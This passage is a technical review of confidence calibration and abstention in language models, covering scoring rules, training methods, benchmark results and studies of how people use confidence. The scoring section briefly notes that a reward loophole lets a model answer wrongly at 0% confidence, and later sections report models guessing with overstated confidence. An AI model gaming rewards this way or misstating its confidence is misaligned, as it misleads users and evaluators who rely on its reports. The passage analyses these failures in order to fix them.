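If the answer has a probability $p$ of being correct, the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[r] = p - p\,(1-c)^2 - (1-p)\,c^2 = p^2 - (c-p)^2$$

The model's expected reward is $p^2 - (c - p)^2$, where $p$ is the probability that its answer is correct and $c$ is its stated confidence. For any given answer, the reward is highest when $c = p$. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% confidence gives an average reward of 0.36, while stating 100% gives 0.20. Because $p^2$ rises with $p$, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct.

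Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier penalty alone, a model could avoid any penalty by giving an answer certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence, while an honest 60% answer would have an expected penalty of 0.24. The choice of penalty matters too. If the negative logarithm of the probability given to the outcome replaced the Brier penalty, the 60% answer would have an expected reward of 0.6 − 0.67 = −0.07. A deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence would again do better, with a reward of 0, even though the logarithmic penalty is also strictly proper.

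### Training on TriviaQA and Natural Questions

Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, compared a Brier reward with a different training signal, using the assistant model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They trained on 18,000 questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions and tested on 2,000 others. The model's answers were fixed before training. For each one, the model was given the question and its answer, wrote a sentence or two on why the answer might be right or wrong, and stated the probability that it was wrong. Since training couldn't change the answers, the Brier reward didn't need a term for correctness.

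The alternative reward compares the stated probability with a target computed beforehand from repeated answers. A separate program turns the sampled answers into vectors and measures how similar each pair is. From the table of similarities it computes the von Neumann entropy,

$$H = -\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the normalised table. If seven of ten answers are identical and the other three are identical to each other but entirely unlike the seven, the eigenvalues are 0.7 and 0.3, and the result is 0.61, the same as semantic entropy. Answers that are partly similar give something in between, so the program doesn't have to decide whether two answers belong in one group.

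Entropy is not a probability, so Jenane and colleagues convert it with Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to a held-out set of graded answers. The output is the target $u_{\text{cal}}$, the estimated chance that the answer is wrong. If the model states a chance of $u$, its reward is

$$R = 1 - \max\big(0.05,\; |u - u_{\text{cal}}|\big)$$

Scoring by absolute difference does not reward exaggeration here, because the target for each question is a fixed number and the model does best by coming within 0.05 of it. It would reward exaggeration if the model were predicting an outcome of 0 or 1.

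The table includes GSM8K, the set of maths word problems, which was not part of the training.

| Version | Trivia: ECE | Trivia: AUROC | Maths: ECE | Maths: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, number only | 0.420 | 0.519 | 0.322 | 0.538 |
| Untrained, with written reflection | 0.342 | 0.662 | 0.223 | 0.622 |
| Brier reward | 0.157 | 0.834 | 0.333 | 0.669 |
| Entropy-based target | 0.072 | 0.815 | 0.032 | 0.667 |

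The trained versions also wrote a reflection, so the second row is the fairer baseline. Both kinds of training greatly improved discrimination on trivia, which temperature scaling could not have done for this model. The Brier reward produced slightly better ranking, while the entropy-based target produced a much lower ECE.

In theory, training with the Brier reward should produce a calibrated model, so the resulting ECE of 0.157 suggests that training ended before the model learned the best policy. One reason may be that the Brier reward is noisier than the entropy-based reward. If an answer has a 40% chance of being wrong, the Brier reward compares the model's number with an outcome of 0 or 1, while the entropy-based reward compares it with a target near 0.4 every time, provided the estimate is good.

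On maths, the Brier-trained model was no better calibrated than the untrained model that stated only a number, and it was worse than the one that reflected first. But its AUROC was higher than both models'. It had learned something about which answers were likely to be right, but its overall confidence didn't match its accuracy on the new questions. The version with the entropy-based target had nearly the same AUROC and an ECE of 0.032. That is an impressive result for one model on one new set, though an AUROC of 0.667 means that many wrong answers still received higher confidence than right ones.

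### What carries over to new questions

Corrections often transfer in only one direction. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* found that corrections fitted on GSM8K improved calibration on GSMHard, a harder set of the same type, but corrections fitted on GSMHard generally worsened calibration on GSM8K. Suppose a model's confidence is always 0.9, and it answers 80% of easy questions and 40% of hard ones correctly. A correction fitted to the easy questions lowers its confidence to 0.8, which reduces the calibration error on hard questions from 0.5 to 0.4. A correction fitted to the hard questions lowers its confidence to 0.4, which raises the calibration error on easy questions from 0.1 to 0.4.

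Rescaling also depends on the original confidences tending to rank right answers above wrong ones. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026) reports that models' confidences on very hard biomedical multiple-choice questions had an AUROC of about 0.5, which means they ranked answers about as well as chance. If right and wrong answers have the same distribution of confidences, rescaling can do no better than give every answer a confidence equal to the average accuracy.

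Yax, Palminteri and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, examined whether training can teach something more general, such as how to recognise a gap in one's knowledge. Ten open-weight models from several developers learned to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering them. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and the test topics did not appear in the training.

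For each question, the researchers compared the prediction with two quantities. One was the model's accuracy, defined as the probability it gave to the correct option. The other was its consistency, which for $M$ options with probabilities $p_j$ is

$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{-\sum_j p_j \ln p_j}{\ln M}$$

Consistency is 0 if all options are equally likely and 1 if the model always chooses the same one. It can differ sharply from accuracy. A model that gives a probability of 0.97 to a wrong option and 0.01 to each of the other three has a consistency of 0.88 and an accuracy of 0.01.

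Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.04, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship). After training, the average correlation was 0.73, but on some subjects confidence tracked consistency more closely than accuracy. On arithmetic, where the test topics resembled the training topics, Qwen3.5-9B's predictions had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. On medical questions, the correlations were 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency. The model predicted high accuracy on many medical questions for which it reliably chose a wrong option, and it never predicted an accuracy below the 25% expected from guessing. Most of the ten models showed the same pattern on science and medicine.

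Yax and colleagues also found that models learn to track consistency early in training and that this ability carries over to other question sets. Models learn to track accuracy later, and only on questions like those in the training data. On unfamiliar subjects, trained confidence may therefore be mainly a substitute for repeated sampling that takes less computation but also misses mistakes the model repeats. The finding may also help explain the maths results for Qwen2.5-7B, since the entropy-based target directly trains confidence to reflect a form of consistency, while the Brier reward trains it to reflect correctness on trivia. The models Yax and colleagues studied didn't write free-form answers, so applying the finding to open-domain questions is an inference.

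*Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) found that training on graded answers from TriviaQA or Jeopardy lost its advantage over other methods on BioASQ, a biomedical dataset. *CALIBER* used maths problems to train models to state one confidence before reasoning and another afterwards. On TriviaQA, its models with 7 and 30 billion parameters had a lower ECE than those trained with the best single-confidence method, but were still noticeably miscalibrated.

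Transfer between versions of a model can be easier than transfer between subjects. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) trained a companion model to estimate the main model's confidence. On versions of the main model from other stages of training, the companion's ECE stayed between 0.092 and 0.119 and its AUROC between 0.869 and 0.893. It worked less consistently on later versions of a model trained with the combined reward for correctness and confidence.

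### Adapting to the test questions

The clearest failure to transfer comes from Zhang, Peng and colleagues, who trained Qwen3-8B with that combined reward on about 14,000 maths problems. The model's stated confidence became well calibrated on a different set of maths problems, but its ECE on Natural Questions fell only from 0.873 to 0.730.

Test-time calibration learning (TTCL) continues training a model on new questions without using the reference answers. The model answers each question several times and states a confidence each time. TTCL treats the most common answer as correct and rewards the model for giving it. It also trains the model to match its stated confidence in each answer to that answer's share of the samples. If seven of ten samples name the Tigris, the model should learn to state 70% confidence in that answer, and 20% in an answer that appears twice.

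The two rewards apply to different tokens, so a poor confidence estimate doesn't penalise the reasoning that led to a good answer. As training makes answers more uniform, their shares rise, which raises the confidence targets. This feedback could lead the model to give one wrong answer with full confidence. Zhang, Peng and colleagues slow the feedback by taking the targets from a running average of earlier samples.

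On Natural Questions, TTCL lowered the maths-trained model's ECE from 0.730 to 0.290. The researchers also applied it to three models that had no earlier calibration training. The table shows results before and after TTCL.

| Question set | Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Qwen3-4B | 15.6% → 17.0% | 0.789 → 0.257 | 0.660 → 0.766 |
| TriviaQA | Qwen3-8B | 24.1% → 26.5% | 0.735 → 0.226 | 0.563 → 0.799 |
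| TriviaQA | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 36.9% → 50.2% | 0.451 → 0.335 | 0.522 → 0.639 |
| Natural Questions | Qwen3-4B | 8.6% → 10.6% | 0.859 → 0.155 | 0.705 → 0.848 |
| Natural Questions | Qwen3-8B | 9.6% → 14.8% | 0.873 → 0.190 | 0.624 → 0.752 |
| Natural Questions | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 14.7% → 23.3% | 0.670 → 0.174 | 0.516 → 0.704 |
| SimpleQA | Qwen3-4B | 1.4% → 2.4% | 0.912 → 0.081 | 0.481 → 0.731 |
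| SimpleQA | Qwen3-8B | 2.2% → 3.5% | 0.906 → 0.352 | 0.564 → 0.623 |
| SimpleQA | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 3.2% → 5.8% | 0.812 → 0.219 | 0.535 → 0.716 |

The falls in ECE are less impressive than they look, because a model that is right on 2.4% of questions would have an ECE of 0.024 if it stated 0% confidence every time. In six of the nine rows, this policy would have a lower ECE than TTCL at the same accuracy. The rise in AUROC in every row is better evidence, because a uniform drop in confidence could not have caused it. The SimpleQA values are the least certain because the models answered so few questions correctly.

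TTCL also trains on the questions used to test it. This suits someone with a fixed batch of questions to answer, but the results don't show how well the adapted model would do on new questions from the same source.

Zhang, Peng and colleagues prove that the confidence objective in TTCL differs from the ideal one by at most $2\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the average gap between an answer's share of the samples and its true probability of being correct. The guarantee is therefore weak when agreement among samples is a poor guide to correctness. If a model wrongly answers "the Euphrates" in every sample, the confidence target is 1, and TTCL trains the model to state full confidence in the wrong answer.

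## Answering only when confidence is high enough

In selective answering, a system gives its answer only if its confidence reaches a threshold. Otherwise it abstains, for example by replying "I don't know".

### Coverage and risk

Coverage is the share of questions the system answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Lowering the confidence threshold raises coverage and usually raises risk. A risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage for every threshold. Researchers often summarise it by the area under the curve, where lower is better, or by the highest coverage at an acceptable risk.

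Model B from the first section gave 50 answers at confidence 0.9, of which 45 were right, and 50 at confidence 0.5, of which 15 were right. With a threshold of 0.75, its coverage is 50% and its risk is 10%. With a threshold of 0.5, it answers every question and its risk is 40%.

Like AUROC, the curve depends only on how the confidences rank the answers, so a developer with graded answers can use it to pick a threshold even if the confidences are miscalibrated. Without graded answers, the developer needs confidences that are calibrated, at least near the threshold. If Model B's confidences were all a tenth as large, a threshold of 0.75 would reject every answer.

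### The threshold rule

The right threshold depends on the cost of a mistake. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs $t/(1-t)$ points and abstaining earns 0. If an answer has a probability $p$ of being right, its expected score is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

The expected score from answering is positive only if $p$, the probability that the answer is correct, exceeds the confidence threshold $t$. A penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer corresponds to a threshold of 0.5, a penalty of 3 to 0.75 and a penalty of 9 to 0.9.

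An overconfident model can lose points even when it applies the rule correctly. Suppose $t = 0.75$, so a wrong answer loses 3 points, and the model states 0.9 confidence on a group of questions but gets only 60% right. Its stated confidence implies an average gain of 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points per answer, but its actual average is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so it should have abstained on the whole group. Underconfidence also lowers the score. A model that states 0.7 but would be right 90% of the time abstains and gives up an average of 0.6 points per question.

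### Familiar and unfamiliar questions

A single threshold works badly if the same confidence corresponds to different accuracy on different kinds of question. Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, studied this with a BERT model trained to extract answers from SQuAD passages. They tested it on mixtures of half SQuAD questions and half questions from one of five other datasets, including TriviaQA and Natural Questions. Every question came with a passage, so the study tested reading comprehension rather than open-domain question answering.

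The model got 81% of the SQuAD questions right but only 18% to 48% of the questions in the other sets. At a confidence of 0.6, it was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD and 45% of the time on unfamiliar questions. When familiar and unfamiliar questions are mixed, this difference harms the confidence ranking as well as the calibration, because wrong answers to unfamiliar questions rank above right answers to familiar ones.

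Kamath and colleagues trained a calibrator that used passage length, answer length, and the model's five highest probabilities. They trained one version on SQuAD alone and another on SQuAD plus an out-of-domain dataset different from the one used in the test. The table gives average coverage over 20 pairings of datasets.

| Source of confidence | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
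|---|---|---|
| Model's own highest probability | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Calibrator, SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Calibrator, SQuAD and another set | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Perfect ranking | 74.9% | 66.6% |

Without passage length as an input, the best calibrator's coverage at 80% accuracy fell to 51.7%. Passages differ greatly in length between the sets, so much of the gain probably came from the calibrator recognising the kind of passage. A model that answers from memory has no passage to give this clue. The calibrator's advantage also almost disappeared when the test questions were all familiar or all unfamiliar.

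### Why a calibrated base model makes errors

Kalai and Vempala argued in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) that better pretraining can't eliminate hallucinations (plausible false statements), even under ideal conditions. If so, abstention matters more. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues extended the argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) to models that receive questions and can reply "I don't know".

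Training with cross-entropy can lead a model to guess instead of abstaining, and this is clearest for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. Suppose the training text states every birthday correctly, and 20% of these statements concern a person whose birthday appears only once. A method that goes back to Alan Turing then estimates that about 20% of new questions from the same source will concern people whose birthdays never appeared. The model can't work out those birthdays from other facts. It could abstain, but the training text answers such questions with dates, and cross-entropy penalises a model that abstains more often than the text does. The model therefore gives a date, although 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong.

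More precisely, let $s$ be the share of the $N$ training examples that are the only one to answer their question, and let $m$ be the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question. With a probability of at least 99%, the model's error rate satisfies

$$\text{error rate} \geq s - \frac{2}{m} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

The term $\delta$ measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability that the model gives to its more likely responses and the share of those responses in the training distribution. With $s = 0.2$, $m = 364$ and $\delta = 0$, the minimum error rate is about 8% for a million examples and 19% for a billion.

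The result assumes that the training text is correct and that test questions follow the same distribution as that text. Errors in the text would add to the model's errors. Users would see fewer errors than the formula implies if they mostly ask about famous people, and more if they ask about obscure people.

More importantly, the theorem concerns errors, not overconfidence. A model that gives each date a probability of 1/365 is almost always wrong, but its confidence is also almost zero. Repeated samples would produce many different dates, and a system with a confidence threshold would abstain. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think selective answering must fail.

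Hallucination is not inevitable after post-training. Kalai and colleagues point out that a database of answers combined with a calculator could reply "I don't know" to everything else and never hallucinate. Such a system would have a large $\delta$ because "I don't know" would appear far more often in its output than in ordinary text. Its confidence in the answers it gives could still match their accuracy.

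### Why grading can reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing because of how benchmarks score them. If a correct answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, the expected score for answering is $p$, the probability of being correct, which is never worse than the 0 for abstaining. This is the threshold rule with $t = 0$. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, including Humanity's Last Exam, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth could give partial credit.

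Their remedy is to put the threshold and the penalty into the instructions of the main benchmarks, instead of adding more tests for hallucination. A model could then show good judgement by answering more questions at a threshold of 0.5 than at 0.9. (They list the penalty for a threshold of 0.75 as 2, but their own formula gives 3.)

The argument proves that this kind of grading favours guessing, but not that it causes most of the guessing in current models. Proving that would require comparing models developed under different scoring rules, which the paper doesn't do. The incentive is also a better explanation for why a model answers rather than abstaining than for why it sounds sure, since right-or-wrong grading ignores stated confidence.

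### AA-Omniscience in 2025 and 2026

AA-Omniscience, the set of 6,000 questions written by an automated agent, does penalise wrong answers. If a model gives $c$ correct and $i$ wrong answers to $n$ questions, Jackson and colleagues calculate

$$\text{index} = 100 \cdot \frac{c-i}{n}, \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{n-c}$$

Abstentions and partly correct answers add nothing to the index. A wrong answer subtracts as much as a correct one adds, so answering raises the expected score only when confidence is above 0.5. The prompt includes the instruction that admitting ignorance is better than answering wrongly, but not the size of the penalty. In November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, so a model that always abstained would have ranked fourth.

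The 2025 results below come from Jackson and colleagues. The GPT-5.5 result comes from The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently*, and the August 2026 results come from Artificial Analysis, the company that runs the benchmark. For each row, the source gives two of the figures, and the rest are calculated using the formulas.

| Model | Date | Correct | Wrong | Abstained or partly correct | Hallucination rate | Index |
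|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Nov 2025 | 36% | 31% | 33% | 49% | 5 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | Nov 2025 | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% | −10 |
| GPT-5.5 | Apr 2026 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% | 20 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Aug 2026 | 61% | 24% | 15% | 62% | 37 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Aug 2026 | 65% | 22% | 13% | 63% | 43 |

The hallucination rate can rise while wrong answers become rarer, because it is calculated only over the questions a model doesn't get right. Fable 5 has a higher rate than Opus 4.1, but it answered 22% of all questions wrongly, compared with 31% for Opus 4.1. Of the answers that were either right or wrong, 25% of Fable 5's were wrong, compared with 39% of GPT-5.5's and 46% of Opus 4.1's.

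The Decoder reported a hallucination rate of 86% for GPT-5.5, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and called GPT-5.5 a step backward in abstaining when it should. This criticism of its abstention is fair, because GPT-5.5 failed to answer 43% of the questions correctly but abstained on at most 6%, though it also had the highest accuracy of any model at the time.

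In August 2026, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%. It is a very small model that presumably declined nearly every question it couldn't answer. By October, Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* listed version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience, whose scores may not be comparable with these.

### Abstention rates and calibration

An abstention rate doesn't show which questions a model declined. Suppose two models would each get 60 of 100 questions right if they answered them all, and each abstains on 40. If the first declines exactly the 40 it would get wrong, its error rate on the questions it answers falls from 40% to zero. If the second declines at random, it loses on average 24 right answers and 16 wrong ones, so its error rate stays at about 40%.

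Even when a model abstains on the right questions, its stated confidence in the remaining answers may be poorly calibrated. A threshold rule treats confidences of 0.8 and 0.99 the same if both are above the threshold. In April 2026, a version of Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience, 17%, according to Artificial Analysis. But when Wang and colleagues asked Grok 4.20 for its confidence on SimpleQA, its ECE was 0.606, the highest of the five models they tested. The questions and possibly the model settings differed, but a low hallucination rate doesn't guarantee that a model's stated confidence is calibrated.

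The *Know2Guess* benchmark measures abstention and stated confidence on the same questions. Meng and colleagues included 213 test questions that have no supported answer, some of them about invented people or records. Qwen3-8B abstained on all of these, but also on 36% of the 867 answerable questions. Qwen3.5-9B's abstentions were much better targeted, covering 92% of the questions without a supported answer and 6% of the answerable ones. But its expected calibration error (ECE) on the questions it answered was 0.477, slightly worse than Qwen3-8B's 0.425.

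High abstention on the unanswerable questions may also be due to their wording. A simple classifier using only words and letter sequences could distinguish them from the answerable ones with an AUROC of 0.98.

### Stating the payoffs in the prompt

Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, tested whether existing models respond to an announced penalty. Their prompt offers 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining. It also asks for a confidence and lists principles such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. With these payoffs, answering is worthwhile only if

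$$p - (1-p) > 0.4, \quad \text{or} \quad p > 0.7$$

Each time the model abstained, the researchers made it give its best guess, which shows how many correct answers it had withheld. The table gives results on PopQA with a plain prompt and with I-CALM. The average payoffs are calculated from the published coverage and error rates.

| Model | Coverage | Wrong among answers given | Correct answers withheld with I-CALM | Average payoff |
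|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 97% → 56% | 53.3% → 35.5% | 19% | −0.05 → 0.34 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% → 71% | 44.4% → 32.2% | 12% | 0.11 → 0.37 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 96% → 45% | 68.3% → 51.5% | 20% | −0.34 → 0.21 |

I-CALM reduced the share of wrong answers in all three models, and the abstentions were far from random. But none of the three had a risk below 30%, as a calibrated model that followed the payoffs would. Abstaining on every question would have earned 0.40, more than any of the three models earned.

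Simply allowing the models to say "I don't know" had less predictable effects. GPT-5 mini's risk fell to 22%, but it withheld 53% of its correct answers, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered only 0.2% of the questions. Another method ranked answers by stated confidence and kept the highest-ranked ones until it matched I-CALM's coverage. It did slightly better than I-CALM for GPT-5 mini, with a risk of 32.3%, but worse for the other two models.

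In a further test, Zong and colleagues raised the announced penalty for GPT-5 mini from 1 to 100. This raised the confidence threshold for answering to about 0.994, but the share of wrong answers barely changed, from 41.8% to 42.5%. Raising the reward for abstaining to 40 reduced the share to 28.5%. The model still gave about two-thirds of its correct answers, even though an answer could earn at most 1 point. GPT-5 mini evidently responded to the encouragement to abstain without calculating the threshold.

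These results suggest that stating a penalty in a benchmark's instructions would have little effect on models that haven't learned to use it. They are consistent with the proposal by Kalai and colleagues, who expect developers to optimise their models for the new scoring.

### Training abstention on Natural Questions

Some rewards train a model to state its confidence accurately, while others train it to decide whether to answer. *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared several rewards of the second kind on Natural Questions, using 19,200 training questions.

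Training with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else eliminated abstention. This is direct evidence that such scoring encourages guessing when it is the training signal, but not that benchmark scores have the same effect. A reward of 1 for correct, 0 for abstaining and −1 for wrong could instead make the model abstain too often. Early in training, many questions produced only wrong answers and abstentions, so abstaining always earned the higher reward on those questions. In one setting, the model soon abstained on every question. All its responses then earned the same reward, so it stopped learning.

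KARL adjusts the reward to each question. The model generates a group of responses to the question. If at least one is correct, correct answers earn 1, while wrong answers and abstentions earn −1. If none is correct, abstentions earn 1 and wrong answers earn −1. Training first uses the right-or-wrong reward on half the questions, so that the model doesn't learn to abstain too early, and then uses the adjusted reward on all of them.

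| Version | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct: correct, abstained, wrong | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct: correct, abstained, wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 38.7%, 6.0%, 55.3% | 23.0%, 32.5%, 44.5% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 56.3%, 0%, 43.7% | 37.0%, 0%, 63.0% |
| Fixed penalty | 34.9%, 53.6%, 11.5% | 11.9%, 83.0%, 5.1% |
| KARL | 42.7%, 40.6%, 16.7% | 26.3%, 49.5%, 24.2% |

Gao and colleagues emphasise that, compared with prompting alone, KARL reduced Llama's wrong answers by 38.6 percentage points and raised its accuracy by 4.0. The comparison with the right-or-wrong reward better shows how many correct answers are lost. Llama trained with that reward answered 56.3% of the questions correctly. With KARL, its rate of wrong answers was 27 points lower, but its accuracy was also 13.6 points lower, a loss of about a quarter of the correct answers. On TriviaQA, which was not part of the training, KARL reduced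 Llama's wrong answers from 27.1% to 8.6% compared with prompting, and its correct answers from 71.6% to 67.9%.

Under the threshold rule, the best of the four versions of Llama depends on how many points a wrong answer loses. KARL scores highest when the loss is between about 0.5 and 1.5 points, which corresponds to thresholds between 0.34 and 0.6. Below that range the version that always guesses scores higher, and above it the version with the fixed penalty does.

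KARL suits fairly low thresholds because its reward penalizes abstaining whenever at least one attempted answer in a group is correct. If the model gets a question right only 10% of the time, a group of eight attempted answers has a 57% chance of including a correct one. A user who needs 90% certainty would want the model to decline that question every time. Training the model to decide when to answer builds in one trade-off for all users, whereas a calibrated confidence would let each user choose a threshold.

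## Studies of how people use a model's confidence

People using an assistant normally see its text but not its token probabilities or repeated answers to the same question. Even well-calibrated confidence is useful only if it changes which answers they accept.

### Confidence inferred from an explanation

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared models' internal confidence with readers' confidence in the same answers. Each of 301 participants in the United States saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was correct without seeing the model's internal confidence. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and GPT-4o mini answered TriviaQA questions without options. Internal confidence was the probability the model assigned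 to its chosen letter on MMLU, and P(True) on TriviaQA.

Of the participants, 122 read the models' ordinary explanations. The other 179 read explanations that expressed one of three levels of confidence, in phrases such as "I am not sure that the answer is...". The table gives ECE and AUROC.

| Model and questions | Internal confidence | Readers, ordinary explanations | Readers, wording matched to confidence |
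|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, MMLU | 0.104, 0.751 | 0.264, 0.589 | 0.150, 0.694 |
| PaLM 2, MMLU | 0.154, 0.746 | 0.291, 0.602 | 0.225, 0.652 |
| GPT-4o mini, TriviaQA | 0.141, 0.781 | 0.165, 0.593 | 0.111, 0.689 |

After reading the models' ordinary explanations, people could tell right answers from wrong ones only a little better than chance, although the models' internal confidence distinguished them fairly well. The difference in expected calibration error (ECE) between people's confidence and the models' was large on MMLU but small on TriviaQA.

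Steyvers and colleagues conclude that users overestimate the accuracy of language models. On TriviaQA, their choice of questions may account for some of the overestimation. They selected 336 questions so that GPT-4o mini's confidence was spread evenly from low to high, and the model got 63% of them right, compared with 85% of the 5,000 questions in the original sample. A participant who expected 85% would look overconfident by 22 percentage points. But selection can't explain the result for PaLM 2, which had almost the same accuracy on the selected MMLU questions (50%) as on the full set (51%).

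Longer explanations made people more confident without helping them spot errors. On TriviaQA, the long explanations had a median of 95 words and the short ones 24. The shortest version gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am sure". People's confidence rose with each increase in length. AUROC averaged 0.54 across all three models for the long explanations and 0.57 for the shortest version. Both figures are low partly because the researchers varied the phrases independently of the model's confidence, so "I am not sure" often came with a right answer.

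The last column of the table is a simulation based on the same judgements. For TriviaQA, the rule was to say "not sure" if the model's confidence was at most 0.50, "somewhat sure" up to 0.60 and "sure" above that. The researchers kept only the judgements for which a participant had seen the phrase that the rule would have chosen. They also picked the cut-offs that gave the best results on those judgements, which biases the results in the method's favour. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, GPT-3.5's readers had an ECE of 0.203 and an AUROC of 0.649, a little over half the improvement in the table.

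Participants judged the model better when its wording matched its confidence, but their own answers were no more accurate. In the MMLU groups, where participants also chose an answer themselves, they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. A reader who doesn't know the subject needs another source or the option to abstain, as well as a warning that an answer is doubtful.

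### Scores shown beside answers

Si and colleagues tested whether seeing confidence scores helps people accept right answers and reject wrong ones. Twenty people each judged 100 answers that the Wikipedia search system gave to questions from Natural Questions, and 35% of the answers were right. Five people saw no confidence scores, five saw the system's original scores, five saw temperature-scaled scores, and five saw the 1 or 0 from ConsCal, which is based on agreement among training checkpoints. The counts below are approximations calculated from the published precision and recall, the two measures that F1 combines.

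| Confidence shown | Right answers accepted, of 35 | Wrong answers accepted, of 65 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22 | 37 | 0.46 |
| Original scores | 23 | 38 | 0.48 |
| Temperature-scaled scores | 25 | 32 | 0.54 |
| ConsCal | 24 | 24 | 0.58 |
| Following ConsCal every time | 29 | 25 | 0.64 |

The original, overconfident scores made almost no difference. Temperature scaling helped, even though it hardly improves how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones. People may have been more willing to reject a wrong answer when its score was low. If so, the size of a confidence score matters to users as well as its rank, which weakens Si and colleagues' own case against temperature scaling.

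People using ConsCal accepted the fewest wrong answers, but they sometimes overruled it and would have done better by always following it. The gains also look modest compared with simple baselines. Accepting every answer gives an F1 of 0.52, higher than either of the first two groups achieved. Rejecting every answer gives 65 correct judgements out of 100, about as many as the ConsCal group made. The ranking of ConsCal and temperature scaling is uncertain because each condition had only five people, and agreement among them was fairly low.

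### What people take a percentage to mean

People can also misunderstand a calibrated confidence score. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight people aged 16 to 29 who used AI tools at least weekly. Some took a confidence of 85% to be the probability that the response was correct. Others thought it was the share of the response that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One participant assumed that high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so she didn't need to. Several switched between interpretations during the interview.

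Warren and colleagues then ran an experiment with 5,151 participants. Each saw a right or wrong chatbot response about gardening, mathematics or medicine. It came with a confidence label, a percentage, another indicator of confidence or sources, or no indicator. The indicators had small effects on how people rated the chatbot, including its accuracy and their trust in it. These effects disappeared once participants learned whether the response was right. Participants were sceptical of medical responses whatever the indicator. The experiment measured people's impressions, so it doesn't show whether a percentage would have changed how they used an answer.

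### Hedging phrases

People respond strongly to phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", which they can understand without an explanation of percentages. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) had participants play a trivia game with an imaginary AI agent called Marvin. The researchers chose questions about national capitals that few people know. In the first test, 25 participants saw only the beginning of each reply, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on Marvin or look up the answer later.

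Nearly 90% of participants relied on Marvin after a confident phrase such as "I'm certain it's", and about 90% chose to look up the answer after an expression of doubt. But nearly 90% also relied on plain statements such as "The answer is...", in effect treating the absence of a hedge as a sign of certainty. This matters because the models that Zhou and colleagues tested in 2023 rarely hedged unless prompted to.

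Three new groups of 25 participants then played 50 rounds with feedback after each decision. Relying on a right answer earned 1 point, relying on a wrong one lost 1, and looking it up earned 0. Half of Marvin's answers were wrong. For one group, Marvin always used confident phrases with right answers and hesitant ones with wrong answers. For another, five of the first 20 rounds paired a confident phrase with a wrong answer. That group scored lower than the first in those rounds and in the last 30, when the phrases were reliable again. Presumably some participants had stopped trusting confident phrases and missed points on right answers. The third group saw five right answers with hedges and also scored lower in the early rounds.

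These results probably overstate how well people use hedges. The researchers excluded the worst-scoring fifth of participants from the games to remove careless ones, but this may also have removed people who misread the phrases. Marvin's wording in the reliable rounds also matched its correctness more closely than any real assistant's does.

*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Kim and colleagues as evidence that first-person expressions of uncertainty can reduce over-reliance when people look for information. According to Warren and colleagues, the same study found that people's reactions were highly sensitive to the phrasing. Warren and colleagues also describe an experiment in which highlighting the uncertain parts of a model's output reduced over-reliance but made people reject more correct responses.

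### Forecasts made from longer answers

A paragraph contains many claims, so a single confidence can't describe it. Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, define the calibration of a longer text by what a reader can predict after reading it. Let $z$ be the text, $x$ a later question on the same subject, and $f(x,z)_y$ the probability that the reader gives to answer $y$. If $Y$ is the correct answer, one version of their condition is

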